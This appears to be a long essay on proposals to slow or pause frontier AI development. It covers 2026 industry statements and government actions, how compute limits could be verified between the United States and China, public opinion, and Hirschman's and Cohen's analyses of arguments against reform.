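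In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and impose a broader duty to pace the frontier. He gave three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. Only the first depends on what others do. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe the third, and he attached no condition about rivals to that promise.

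The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties. This is the right question because it separates people who would stop if they were assured that others would too from people who don't think stopping is desirable, whom inspections would not persuade. Mowshowitz presumes that Amodei's answer is no. Judging by the November essay, Amodei is conditionally willing to slow down but not to stop.

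### Agreement within hours

Sam Altman wrote the same day that he agreed about pacing the frontier and OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis thought that "the direction is correct" but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies had already signed a petition asking the US government to help set a deliberate pace for automated AI development.

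The four men may not have been endorsing the same thing. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them may protect a company's customers, but its own systems would become more capable just as fast, and the worst accidents Amodei describes could start inside the laboratory.

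The timing made people suspicious, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to go public. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was boasting of a possible market worth $30 trillion. If every company slowed down, Anthropic would stay ahead. Karpf's newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* adds that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale.

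The suspicion is reasonable but proves little, because a promise to grow more slowly is an odd way to attract investors. It seems more useful to ask what the promises would force anyone to do. Amodei compares his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish them, but an invited evaluator has no such power. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. Companies that find it this hard to be open with evaluators they chose themselves will find it harder with inspectors from a rival country.

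### What happened next

President Trump rejected the call, arguing that the United States must not lose its lead over China and that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. But on 29 September he presented a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed by Amodei, Musk, the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. Under the accord, companies should set up internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and none of these four measures limits how fast anyone may proceed.

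Antitrust law makes it hard for AI companies to act on an offer to slow down if others do. Competitors who agree to hold back a product are normally breaking that law, which is why Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver. On 18 September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

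OpenAI held back a model without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI accepted the risk that a rival would use the delay to win customers. But it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the episode is better evidence that a company will delay a flawed product than that it will slow its research.

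By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, which Transformer compared. None of them is law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to pacing AI development because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

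On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain is also waiting for other countries.

China's first public reaction was hostile. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper that Alberto quotes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance. The two governments took steps in September towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Trump spoke of joint guardrails after the November meeting in Shenzhen, but neither step restricts what anyone can build.

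### Is it an easy problem?

Five months before the September statements, Grace asked in "An easy coordination problem?" what was supposed to be so difficult. She asked whether Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei could really not get a mutual pause if they discussed it and decided they wanted one. They are rich, clever and powerful, and one of them has been a world team champion at the board game Diplomacy. They would also need China's leader, but she wondered whether anyone had established that he is beyond reason or incentives, or that they have nothing he wants. She didn't feel that the four were bringing their "A game".

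One objection is that these men have less power than she supposes. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, staff and investors forced his return within five days. A board might quickly replace a chief executive who halted the company's main work. New companies could also hire the researchers who wanted to continue, so a pact among four firms would work only if a government enforced it on everyone else.

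September partly tested her idea. The four reached public agreement in hours, and within three weeks two of them had signed a document beside the president, while colleagues signed for the other two companies. Access and communication were evidently not the obstacles. But the accord they obtained was on audits, the president still opposed slowing down, and subscribers sued the companies in the meantime.

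She asks what would happen if the four decided they wanted to pause. The best objection is that they may not want to. Amodei says plainly that he doesn't, and Musk doubts that research will slow. Her essay is persuasive against people who say they long for a pause and find it impossible to arrange, but less so against people who would like somewhat more time and also want the product.

### How anyone could check

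Assurance that the others are slowing down depends on being able to detect cheating. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research while letting people keep using current, safe systems. Verification is a key part of the agreement because the parties don't trust each other.

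Large, physical things are the easiest to check. California's SB 53 starts to apply at training runs of 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training, so a run of that size needs about 29,000 of them for 100 days. With cooling, they draw about 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the building, and the power company knows who is paying for the electricity.

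Inspectors could also track the chips. Very few factories can make advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines they need. Governments could require a serial number for each chip and compare the factories' records with what inspectors count in declared data centres. Counting alone isn't enough, because if the world had 10 million such chips, the 29,000 in the example would be only 0.3 percent of them. No accounting system is likely to be that accurate, especially for chips sold before anyone kept records. A cheat would still need somewhere to run the hidden chips, but could spread them over many small sites if it accepted slower computing.

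It is harder to tell whether a declared data centre is serving customers or training a new model. In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model in training. The developer would also record the data and code used, and inspectors could rerun a few randomly chosen parts of the training to check the record. Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips, which hampers training much more than it hampers answering questions. These methods need secure hardware and a way to protect trade secrets, and rival states have not yet tried them on each other.

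Staff can also reveal what a project is doing. A large project has hundreds of them, and in September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned publicly because he thought the companies were gambling with people's lives. Someone like him would find it harder to speak out from a secret Chinese or American military programme.

Suppose all these methods together have a 15 percent chance of exposing a secret project in any month. The chance of exposing it within a year is then 1 − 0.85¹², or about 86 percent. This calculation assumes the months are independent, but a project that is well hidden in January is probably well hidden in June, so the true figure would be lower.

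### Where checking fails

The most serious weakness of a limit on training compute is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach that limit, so the rule leaves little room for cheating today. But suppose researchers cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. After five years, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take about 4 × 10²³, which is below the limit, and sixteen H100s could train it in about two years.

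This is why the proposed agreement restricts research as well. Research is hard to inspect, because a small team can make progress with a whiteboard and a few chips. Governments could ban publication, close the relevant teams and protect whistleblowers, but this would restrict scientific freedom, and many people would resent it. A method that works on a small model often works less well on a large one, so researchers need big experiments to find out which ideas matter. A limit on chips therefore slows algorithmic progress too, though nobody knows by how much.

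AI poses a problem that arms control has not faced before, because an agreement that lets people keep using today's models also lets them use those models to look for better algorithms. To enforce Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement, someone would have to check what a company's own AI agents are working on, since this research looks like ordinary use from outside.

### What China would be agreeing to

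Amodei wants China to coordinate with the United States and also wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A deal on those terms would require China to accept staying behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't agree to permanent second place, and that the United States should use the threat of throttling China's progress to obtain a mutual deal.

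The terms of a deal affect how reliably inspectors have to catch cheating. In the earlier race example, with risks of 20 percent if both countries race and 10 percent if one does, mutual restraint is worth 80 to each country, racing alone 90 and a mutual race 56. Let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat, after which the other side starts racing too. Cheating is then worth 90(1 − *d*) + 56*d*, which is less than 80 when *d* is above about 29 percent. If the deal locks a country into second place, restraint might be worth only 60 to it, and *d* would have to exceed about 88 percent to make cheating worth less than restraint. The table adds the case with higher risks.

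| Value of the deal to a country | Detection needed, risks of 20% and 10% | Detection needed, risks of 30% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (equal terms) | 29% | None |
| 60 (second place) | 88% | 58% |

The figures are invented and assume that inspectors catch a cheating country before it gains a useful head start. Even so, fairer terms can deter much of the cheating that people usually expect inspectors to deter. A country that thinks AI is more dangerous also needs less monitoring, so evidence of danger makes a slowdown easier to verify as well as giving countries more reason to want one.

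The United States may also be able to slow down somewhat without a deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the Americans closely. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait six more months to learn from it. Limits on American computing power would use up part of the lead but probably not all of it. If this is right, an American slowdown would partly meet the condition in "we would if they did", because it would slow the followers too.

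### The order against Claude Fable

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 is evidence that governments can restrain AI companies. On 12 June, three days after the public launch of Claude Fable 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access to that model and to Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers to make sure that it complied, although the government had not ordered a general shutdown.

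The order's legal basis is less clear than its effect. Anthropic described it as an "export controls directive" that cited "national security authorities", but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order. American export rules already treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which would explain why the order applied to people in California. The company and the government had quarrelled before. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March.

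Without a new law, officials got one of the world's most advanced models withdrawn from public use on the day their order arrived. This refutes the idea that frontier AI moves too fast for the state to control, even though the product line returned to the market when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public in November.

The order is weaker evidence about a slowdown. The government restricted who could use two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic from training the next one, although a company whose foreign researchers can't use its best models will probably work more slowly. Anthropic obeyed at once, but a developer in China would have had no reason to. An unpublished order aimed at one company also gives rivals no assurance, because they can't see what the rule is or whether it will apply to them. A pacing agreement would need the same government power, exercised under public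 rules.

### What the public wants

Most Americans have favoured caution on AI in polls for years, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In April 2023, YouGov found that 69 percent of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. At about the same time, the research group Rethink Priorities ran a poll on a pause that included a neutral option, and found 51 percent in favour and 25 percent against. When Gallup asked people to choose in 2025, 80 percent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant slower development, and 9 percent preferred developing AI as quickly as possible.

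The Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four percent said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody ever should. Only 5 percent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, so its choice of questions deserves some caution, but Gallup, which does not, found a similar imbalance. These surveys don't show how much people would give up for a slowdown, or whether the issue would change their vote.

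People's willingness to act if others do also depends on what they expect of one another, and the best measurements of this come from research on climate policy. In 2024, Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk published a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that only 43 percent of people in their country would. Those who expected more of others were also more willing to contribute.

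A gap like the one among the traders in the vaccine market may also exist inside AI companies. The employees' petition is an easy remedy. It didn't commit anyone to stop work, but anyone who had assumed they were alone could see that more than 1,000 people had signed.

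## The same objections in earlier debates

Critics of earlier reforms made many of the objections that people now make to slowing AI. Albert Hirschman, the economist who named the perversity thesis, traced three of them through two centuries of politics in *The Rhetoric of Reaction: Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy* (1991). He began with the sociologist T. H. Marshall's history, in which Western societies won civil rights in the eighteenth century, the vote in the nineteenth and the welfare state in the twentieth. Each advance met fierce resistance, and Hirschman studied the opponents' arguments.

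Hirschman explained in his 1988 lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* that opponents of reform seldom attacked its goal. The public liked the goal, so opponents endorsed it, sincerely or not, and then argued that the reform was a bad way to reach it. People who accept the danger of AI but reject the proposals for reducing it argue in much the same way.

### Perversity, futility and jeopardy

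According to the perversity thesis, a reform makes the problem it addresses worse. The claim that AI regulation would backfire has the same form. One of Hirschman's examples is the debate over England's Poor Laws, which provided public help for the poor. Critics from Daniel Defoe to Thomas Malthus argued that this help encouraged idleness and so increased poverty. In 1834, Parliament agreed with them and made the workhouse the only source of assistance, with conditions harsh enough to deter people from applying. The workhouses caused such an outcry that the argument stayed discredited for a long time.

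The futility thesis is that a reform will change nothing important. The inevitability and futility claims about AI are versions of it, and the replacement argument applies it to a single person or company. When democracy was spreading in the late nineteenth century, the Italian social theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto argued that a small elite would keep ruling no matter who could vote. With hindsight, Hirschman found it easy to argue that the many writers who disparaged democracy in this period shared the blame for its collapse in Italy and Germany. To the extent that they did, he thought, their prophecy was the most striking self-fulfilling one in history.

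The jeopardy thesis holds that a reform may work but would endanger something valuable that people have already won. Hirschman's example is Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). As Hirschman summarises it, Hayek argued that a democratic government needs broad agreement, and that people can agree on only a few common tasks. Hayek concluded that a state that takes on many more must use coercion, which destroys liberty and democracy. Western European countries built large welfare states over the next few decades and remained democracies.

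Two objections to slowing AI are jeopardy arguments about liberty. One is that enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require a police state, and the other is that a country that stopped racing would lose its freedom to a rival. The complaint that a pause would delay new medicines fits the jeopardy pattern less well, because nobody has those medicines yet.

### Why futility and perversity conflict

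Hirschman observed that it is difficult to argue both that a reform is futile and that it will make things much worse, and that different critics usually make the two arguments. The first assumes that society hardly responds to the reform, while the second requires a strong response.

The blog post *Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* (2013) explains the conflict with an example from American welfare policy. The political scientist Charles Murray argued that benefits gave poor people a reason not to work. The economist George Stigler argued that the middle class, as the largest group of voters, would divert welfare spending to itself. But if the money goes to the middle class, it can't have much effect on how poor people behave.

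Some people do use both arguments. Shorten (2015), in *Reactionary rhetoric reconsidered*, says Hirschman thought opponents typically begin by claiming that a reform will achieve nothing, then turn to its bad effects once it plainly has some. Shorten thinks Hirschman was too quick to see this as calculated, since people can sincerely hold inconsistent views.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe from AI is 30 percent. Someone who calls an American halt on new data centres futile expects the risk to stay at about 30 percent, while someone who says the halt would backfire might expect it to rise to 34. These claims contradict each other if they are about the same halt, but a person can consistently make them about different measures, for example by thinking that voluntary pledges would leave the risk at 30 percent and that the halt would raise it to 34.

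Even that person can't also call every action futile. If the halt would add four points of risk and has a real chance of becoming law, defeating it is worthwhile. The person should also consider whether another policy, such as a treaty covering more countries, would lower the risk.

The inevitability claim is easier to combine with the backfire claim. A person can consistently say that an American halt wouldn't prevent superintelligence and would leave it to less careful developers, because the first point is about whether someone builds it and the second is about how dangerous it will be.

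A critic can also be unsure without being inconsistent. They might give a rule an 80 percent chance of doing nothing and a 20 percent chance of adding five points of risk. That is a mild claim that the rule would backfire, since it would add one point of risk on average, and it leaves out any chance that the rule would help.

Futility on its own is a poor reason to oppose anything. Dunn (1991), in *A New Book by Albert Hirschman*, notes that an action with no important consequences is much less alarming than one with bad consequences. The blogger who explained the welfare example used to collect signatures for Amnesty International and met men who wouldn't sign a petition for a political prisoner because they thought it couldn't make a difference. If signing made no difference, their only reason to refuse was the few seconds it would take.

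Hirschman also thought that reforms backfire much less often than critics claim. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to increase the total number of deaths. In Colombia, most local accounts held that a 1936 land law had only led landowners to evict their tenants, but Hirschman examined the record and found that the law had done a fair amount of good. He argued that governments usually change policy in small steps, so they can notice harmful effects and correct them. This is less reassuring about AI, because if a badly designed treaty on superintelligence failed, there might be no chance to correct it.

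### Arguments for delay in climate policy

Many opponents of climate policy now accept that the planet is warming but object to the remedies. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) lists twelve arguments of this kind. The researchers started with arguments they knew from their own work as social scientists, then refined the list using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018 and media coverage in Germany, Britain, Norway and the United States. British and German public funders and two foundations supported the work. The researchers favour strong climate action and wrote the paper partly to help others answer these arguments.

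"Discourses of Climate Delay" sorts arguments for delaying climate action into four groups, according to whether the speaker denies that acting is our responsibility, that large changes are necessary, that action is worth its costs, or that it is still possible. Some of the paper's examples could be about AI with few changes. The president of the Australian Young Liberals said that if Australia stopped emitting altogether, other countries "would simply increase their emissions". A *New Yorker* article said that the climate apocalypse was coming and that people needed to admit they couldn't prevent it.

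The table gives a rough match between the objections to slowing AI, Hirschman's theses and the climate arguments.

| Objection to slowing AI | Hirschman's thesis | Closest climate argument |
|---|---|---|
| It is inevitable, or action is futile | Futility | Change is impossible, or it is too late |
| Someone else will build it | Futility, for one company or person | Other countries would emit more |
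| A rival would win the race | Jeopardy | Other countries would gain an economic advantage |
| Regulation would raise the danger | Perversity | None |
| Enforcement would destroy liberty | Jeopardy | Climate policy would destroy livelihoods |

The backfire claim about AI is in one respect bolder than the usual objections to climate policy, because none of the twelve arguments is that such policy would heat the planet further.

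Lamb and colleagues accept that these arguments often contain some truth and that people may make them in good faith. They also say their paper can't show how often people use the arguments. In a reply, *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay*, Stern (2020) points out that supporters of climate action can cause delay too, for instance by insisting on transformational change and rejecting anything smaller.

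### Counting the claims

People often say that opponents of climate policy used to deny global warming and now argue that the solutions won't work. Two large counts support part of this claim.

Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, collected 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 blogs published between 1998 and 2020. They trained a program on about 87,000 hand-labelled paragraphs and used it to sort about 4.6 million. At first, the think tanks attacked climate solutions about as often as they attacked climate science and scientists, but after 2008 they concentrated on solutions. In the second quarter of 2009, as the House of Representatives prepared to vote on a bill to limit emissions, more than 40 percent of their claims were that climate policy is harmful.

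The blogs still attacked science and scientists more than anything else, though their attacks on policy increased. In these years, the think tanks never focused mainly on claims that warming isn't happening, isn't caused by people or isn't serious.

Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, used a language model to classify speeches in the US Congress since 1994. The model scored 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy. Speeches were about five times as likely to attack climate solutions during Joe Biden's presidency as in the mid-2000s. More than a third of all the contrarian claims were about the cost of those solutions. Republicans made 6,351 speeches against climate solutions, and Democrats made 414. Members of Congress added these newer objections to the older denial of the science, which didn't decline sharply.

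A study of five million tweets from 2022, whose abstract appears on the website Skeptical Science, found that more than half of the contrarian claims attacked people and groups involved in climate issues. So although objections to solutions have become more common in think tanks and in Congress, they haven't replaced the older claims everywhere.

These counts are not fully independent. University researchers produced the two larger ones, and four of them worked on both. One of the four, John Cook, ran Skeptical Science for several years, and the 2021 count built on that site's catalogue of claims, according to the review *Foundations of climate change denial*. J. Timmons Roberts worked on the Congress count and the list of twelve arguments. All these researchers regard opposition to climate action as a problem, which may have affected how they defined their categories.

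Coan and colleagues also had funding data for 14 think tanks. Those that got a larger share of their money from ten major conservative donors spent less of their effort attacking solutions and more attacking science and scientists, though 14 organisations are too few to establish much.

The counts cover institutions whose staff and members change, so they don't show that any particular person switched from one objection to another. The timing of legislation can also explain part of the increase. Attacks on climate solutions peaked when Congress was considering climate bills, and people say more about a policy when someone proposes it. For the same reason, objections to AI regulation would probably increase as more bills appear, even if nobody changed their mind.

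### Familiar arguments can be true

Edmund Burke, Hirschman's first example of the perversity thesis, warned in 1790 that the French Revolution would end in oligarchy and bloodshed. Dunn notes that Burke was right in the short term. Dunn also thinks Hirschman should have classed Burke under the jeopardy thesis, because Burke's main fear was that rebuilding the whole state would destroy rights people already had.

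An argument may recur for two centuries because it appeals to people or because it is often correct. *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) concludes that evidence sometimes supports the three objections but that they are often speculation. Both the left and the right use them. As a reader of the 2013 blog post pointed out, supporters of abortion rights say restrictions won't reduce the number of abortions and will make them more dangerous. People who want a binding treaty on AI similarly argue that voluntary promises are futile. David Karpf makes a fairly good argument of this kind when he complains that invited evaluators have no power over AI companies.

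In a later article for The American Prospect, Hirschman listed three matching habits of reformers: they warn that disaster will follow unless people act at once, claim that history is on their side, and insist that all good reforms help one another. He thought the warning of disaster was the easiest to give up, and advised reformers to argue that their reforms are right instead. Campaigners against superintelligence can hardly take this advice, because the warning is their main argument. The magazine Chronicles objected that such warnings are sometimes true, citing Chiang Kai-shek, who failed to carry out land reform in China and ended up in exile on Taiwan. The claim that history is on one's side is more common among people who want to build AI quickly, such as Mechanize's founders.

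In Hirschman's cases, reformers wanted to change society and their critics opposed the changes. With AI, the companies are bringing about the change, so a person who says that superintelligence would endanger democracy or human life is also making a jeopardy argument, against the technology. Hirschman's categories help people recognise an argument and ask what evidence it needs, but they don't show which side is right.

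He advised reformers to look for the real dangers in their own proposals, since their opponents certainly will. He added that they shouldn't search for every conceivable bad effect, because some bad effects, and some of the remedies, appear only after a reform begins.

### Partial cuts in emissions

Climate policy differs from AI policy in a way that matters for the futility thesis, because each tonne of carbon dioxide that a country cuts prevents a little warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that a trillion tonnes add about 0.45°C. A country that eliminates emissions of 400 million tonnes a year keeps 10 billion tonnes out of the air over 25 years, which prevents about 0.0045°C of warming. If emissions elsewhere rise by 14 percent of the amount cut, the average in the modelling studies that Branger and Quirion reviewed, the benefit falls to about 0.0039°C.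 That is tiny, but a hundred such cuts would prevent about a hundred times as much warming.

The danger from AI may not shrink in proportion like this, since one uncontrolled system could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The claim that acting alone achieves almost nothing is false for a country that cuts its emissions, but it could therefore be nearly true for an AI company that stops while its rivals continue.

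## How these stops differ from disagreement about the facts

Whether an AI company that stops alone achieves almost nothing is a question of fact, even if nobody knows the answer. So is whether China would keep a treaty, or whether a ban would drive researchers abroad. On this view, the final stops are the same kind of disagreement as the earlier ones. People get off early because of a belief about the danger and late because of a belief about the remedies, and evidence could show that either belief is wrong. Similarly, a patient may refuse an operation because she doubts the diagnosis or the benefit of surgery, and a doctor would answer either doubt with evidence.

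The boundary between early and final stops is also blurred. "We have a safe AI development process" is one of the eleven early stops, but it is a forecast of what companies and governments will do. Someone who thinks governments would shut down a dangerous system in time is predicting how governments behave, as is someone who thinks they would never agree on a treaty.

Better evidence alone may not settle the argument, because five features of the final stops suggest that they involve more than disagreement about the facts. Each feature has exceptions.

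### Beliefs that help make themselves true

A forecast about people can change what they do. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose customers hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails within two days. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to behave in ways that make it come true. The people who spread the rumour can then point to the closed bank as proof that they were right.

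Predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit, but predicting a war can help cause it. If two nations believe that war between them is inevitable, each builds up weapons in defence and sees the other's weapons as a threat. An AI race could start the same way. Borretti describes a similar step inside AI companies in *On Inevitability*. An executive who thinks superintelligence is coming soon, whatever anyone does, concludes that her own company must build it first.

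Pessimism can defeat a treaty when enough votes depend on whether members expect it to pass. Suppose a treaty on superintelligence needs 60 votes in a parliament of 100. Whatever they expect, 30 members will vote for it and 30 will vote against it. The other 40 will vote for it only if they expect it to pass, because they don't want to anger the AI companies for nothing. The treaty gets 70 votes and passes if everyone expects it to pass, but gets only 30 and fails if everyone expects it to fail.

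If there were only 20 waverers and 50 firm opponents, the treaty would get at most 50 votes and fail whatever anyone expected, so the pessimists would be right. If one ordinary member alone changes her forecast, the treaty gets 31 votes instead of 30. Her own pessimism is therefore accurate and nearly harmless, even though the pessimism she shares with the others defeats the treaty. A party leader who could sway 30 waverers has more reason to be careful about what he predicts, because those 30 votes would be enough to pass it.

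Beliefs about the danger can affect the danger too. If enough developers think AI could kill everyone, they may take enough care to prevent it, which would be what Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy". A widespread belief that companies have safety under control could make those companies careless. But nobody's opinion affects whether very intelligent machines tend to become kind. The real division is therefore between beliefs about people, which include most of the final stops, and beliefs about machines.

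Merton's main example suggests how hard such beliefs are to change. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because they regarded them as strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers did take strikers' jobs. This almost stopped in industries where unions later admitted them, which suggests that exclusion had caused it. Merton doubted that education alone could end such a cycle. If he was right, a small agreement that governments can see working may achieve more than telling them that a treaty is possible.

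### "Cannot" and "will not"

People who say that companies or countries cannot stop building AI often mean that they will not. The difference matters because inability excuses people in a way that unwillingness usually doesn't. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) accepts for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. But he counts people as able to do something if they would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up, which means that people can do many things they never will.

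Estlund's example is Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill has no illness or phobia, but he is so selfish that he can't bring himself to dispose of it properly. Estlund thinks it would be silly to conclude that Bill has no duty to stop. Everyone would still have that duty even if they were all as selfish as Bill.

The head of an AI company who says it can't stop training its next model is usually in Bill's position. If she and her board ordered a halt and stuck to it, the training would stop. She probably means that the company would lose too much by stopping. That may be a good reason to continue, but continuing is still a choice, and other people can ask whether it is right.

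Philosophers disagree about people like Bill. David Wiens challenged the argument, Estlund (2015) defended it in *Reply to Wiens*, and Southwood thinks it fails but that its failure points to a better one. Their dispute is about duties that human nature might prevent people from wanting to fulfil. Declining to train a model is hardly one of these, so the dispute has little bearing on AI.

Unwillingness still matters in planning, and Estlund agrees that a practical proposal is worthless if it ignores how people will behave. He discusses Professor Procrastinate, a character whom Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter invented in 1986. The professor ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. But he would never write it, so many philosophers think he ought to decline. Similarly, two governments may have a duty to sign and keep a treaty, yet do better not to sign if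 they would cheat. The fact that they would cheat is then a good objection to the treaty, but it doesn't excuse them for cheating.

Whether someone's unwillingness counts as an obstacle depends on who is trying to act. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, treat feasibility as a relation between particular agents, actions and outcomes in particular circumstances. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, measures how feasible an outcome *O* is for an agent by its probability if the agent takes the best action available:

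feasibility of *O* = P(*O* | the agent's best action).

Other people's motives can lower this probability, but the agent's own can't, because the formula assumes that the agent has chosen to act. Kim Jong-un could easily let North Koreans emigrate, so their emigration is highly feasible for him. It is much less feasible for Australia to take them in, because Australia can't make him open the border.

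Suppose an AI company's chief executive has a 90 percent chance of halting work at her company for six months if she orders it, since the board might overrule her. A minister who proposes a law to halt it has a 30 percent chance, and a junior engineer who circulates a petition has a 1 percent chance. All three may say that the company can't stop. The engineer is nearly right about what he can achieve, but the chief executive is presenting her own preference as an obstacle.

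An action can also require a sacrifice without being any less feasible. *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility* (Silva 2019) compares an American senator with campaigners who want a health bill to pass. The campaigners need time and money to persuade other people. The senator only has to vote, and she can do that even though she may lose her seat for it.

"Cannot" is easiest to defend when it is about the whole industry. Lawford-Smith counts a group as an agent only if it has a way of making decisions together, and competing AI companies have none. Each company could stop by itself, but there may be nobody who can stop them all. That could change. Lawford-Smith gives the example of someone who can't speak Portuguese today but can enrol in a class. Similarly, companies and governments could set up a body to make joint decisions if enough of them were willing.

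### When the speaker makes the premise true

In 1988, the British government cut the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. A common defence of the cut was that talented people would work less at the higher rate, which would leave the poor worse off. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, pointed out that this argument sounds worse when the talented people make it themselves. He compared it with an argument about a kidnapping:

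1. Children should be with their parents.
2. The kidnapper will not return this child unless the parents pay.
3. So the parents should pay.

A friend of the family could say this without shame. If the kidnapper says it, the second premise becomes "I shall not return your child unless you pay me". The premise is still true, and the parents may still have to pay. But the kidnapper makes it true himself, so the parents can ask him for a justification that he can't give.

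Cohen developed this into what he called the interpersonal test. An argument for a policy passes if any member of society could use it to justify the policy to any other. It fails if the people whose behaviour it relies on couldn't justify that behaviour to the rest. Cohen noticed that people often avoid having to justify their own behaviour by referring to themselves in the third person. For example, British academics who wanted higher pay and were thinking of emigrating warned that "academics will go abroad" rather than "we'll go abroad".

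A similar argument about AI is that companies will build superintelligence whatever anyone says, so the government should prepare for it instead of trying to prevent it. The explanation someone should give for claiming that AI will be built depends on who they are.

| Speaker | Whose choices the speaker is predicting | A fair question in reply |
|---|---|---|
| A bystander | Almost entirely other people's | How do you know? |
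| A minister | The companies' and her own government's | What have you tried? |
| The head of an AI laboratory | Her rivals' and her own | Why are you building it? |

A bystander who says that dangerous AI is inevitable only needs evidence. A minister who says so also has to explain why her government would let it happen. The head of a laboratory building it needs a justification, because she can't treat her own plans as a fact she has discovered. Fast Company applied Cohen's kidnapper example to Dario Amodei's warnings that AI will eliminate jobs. The reasoning is the same when the harm is extinction.

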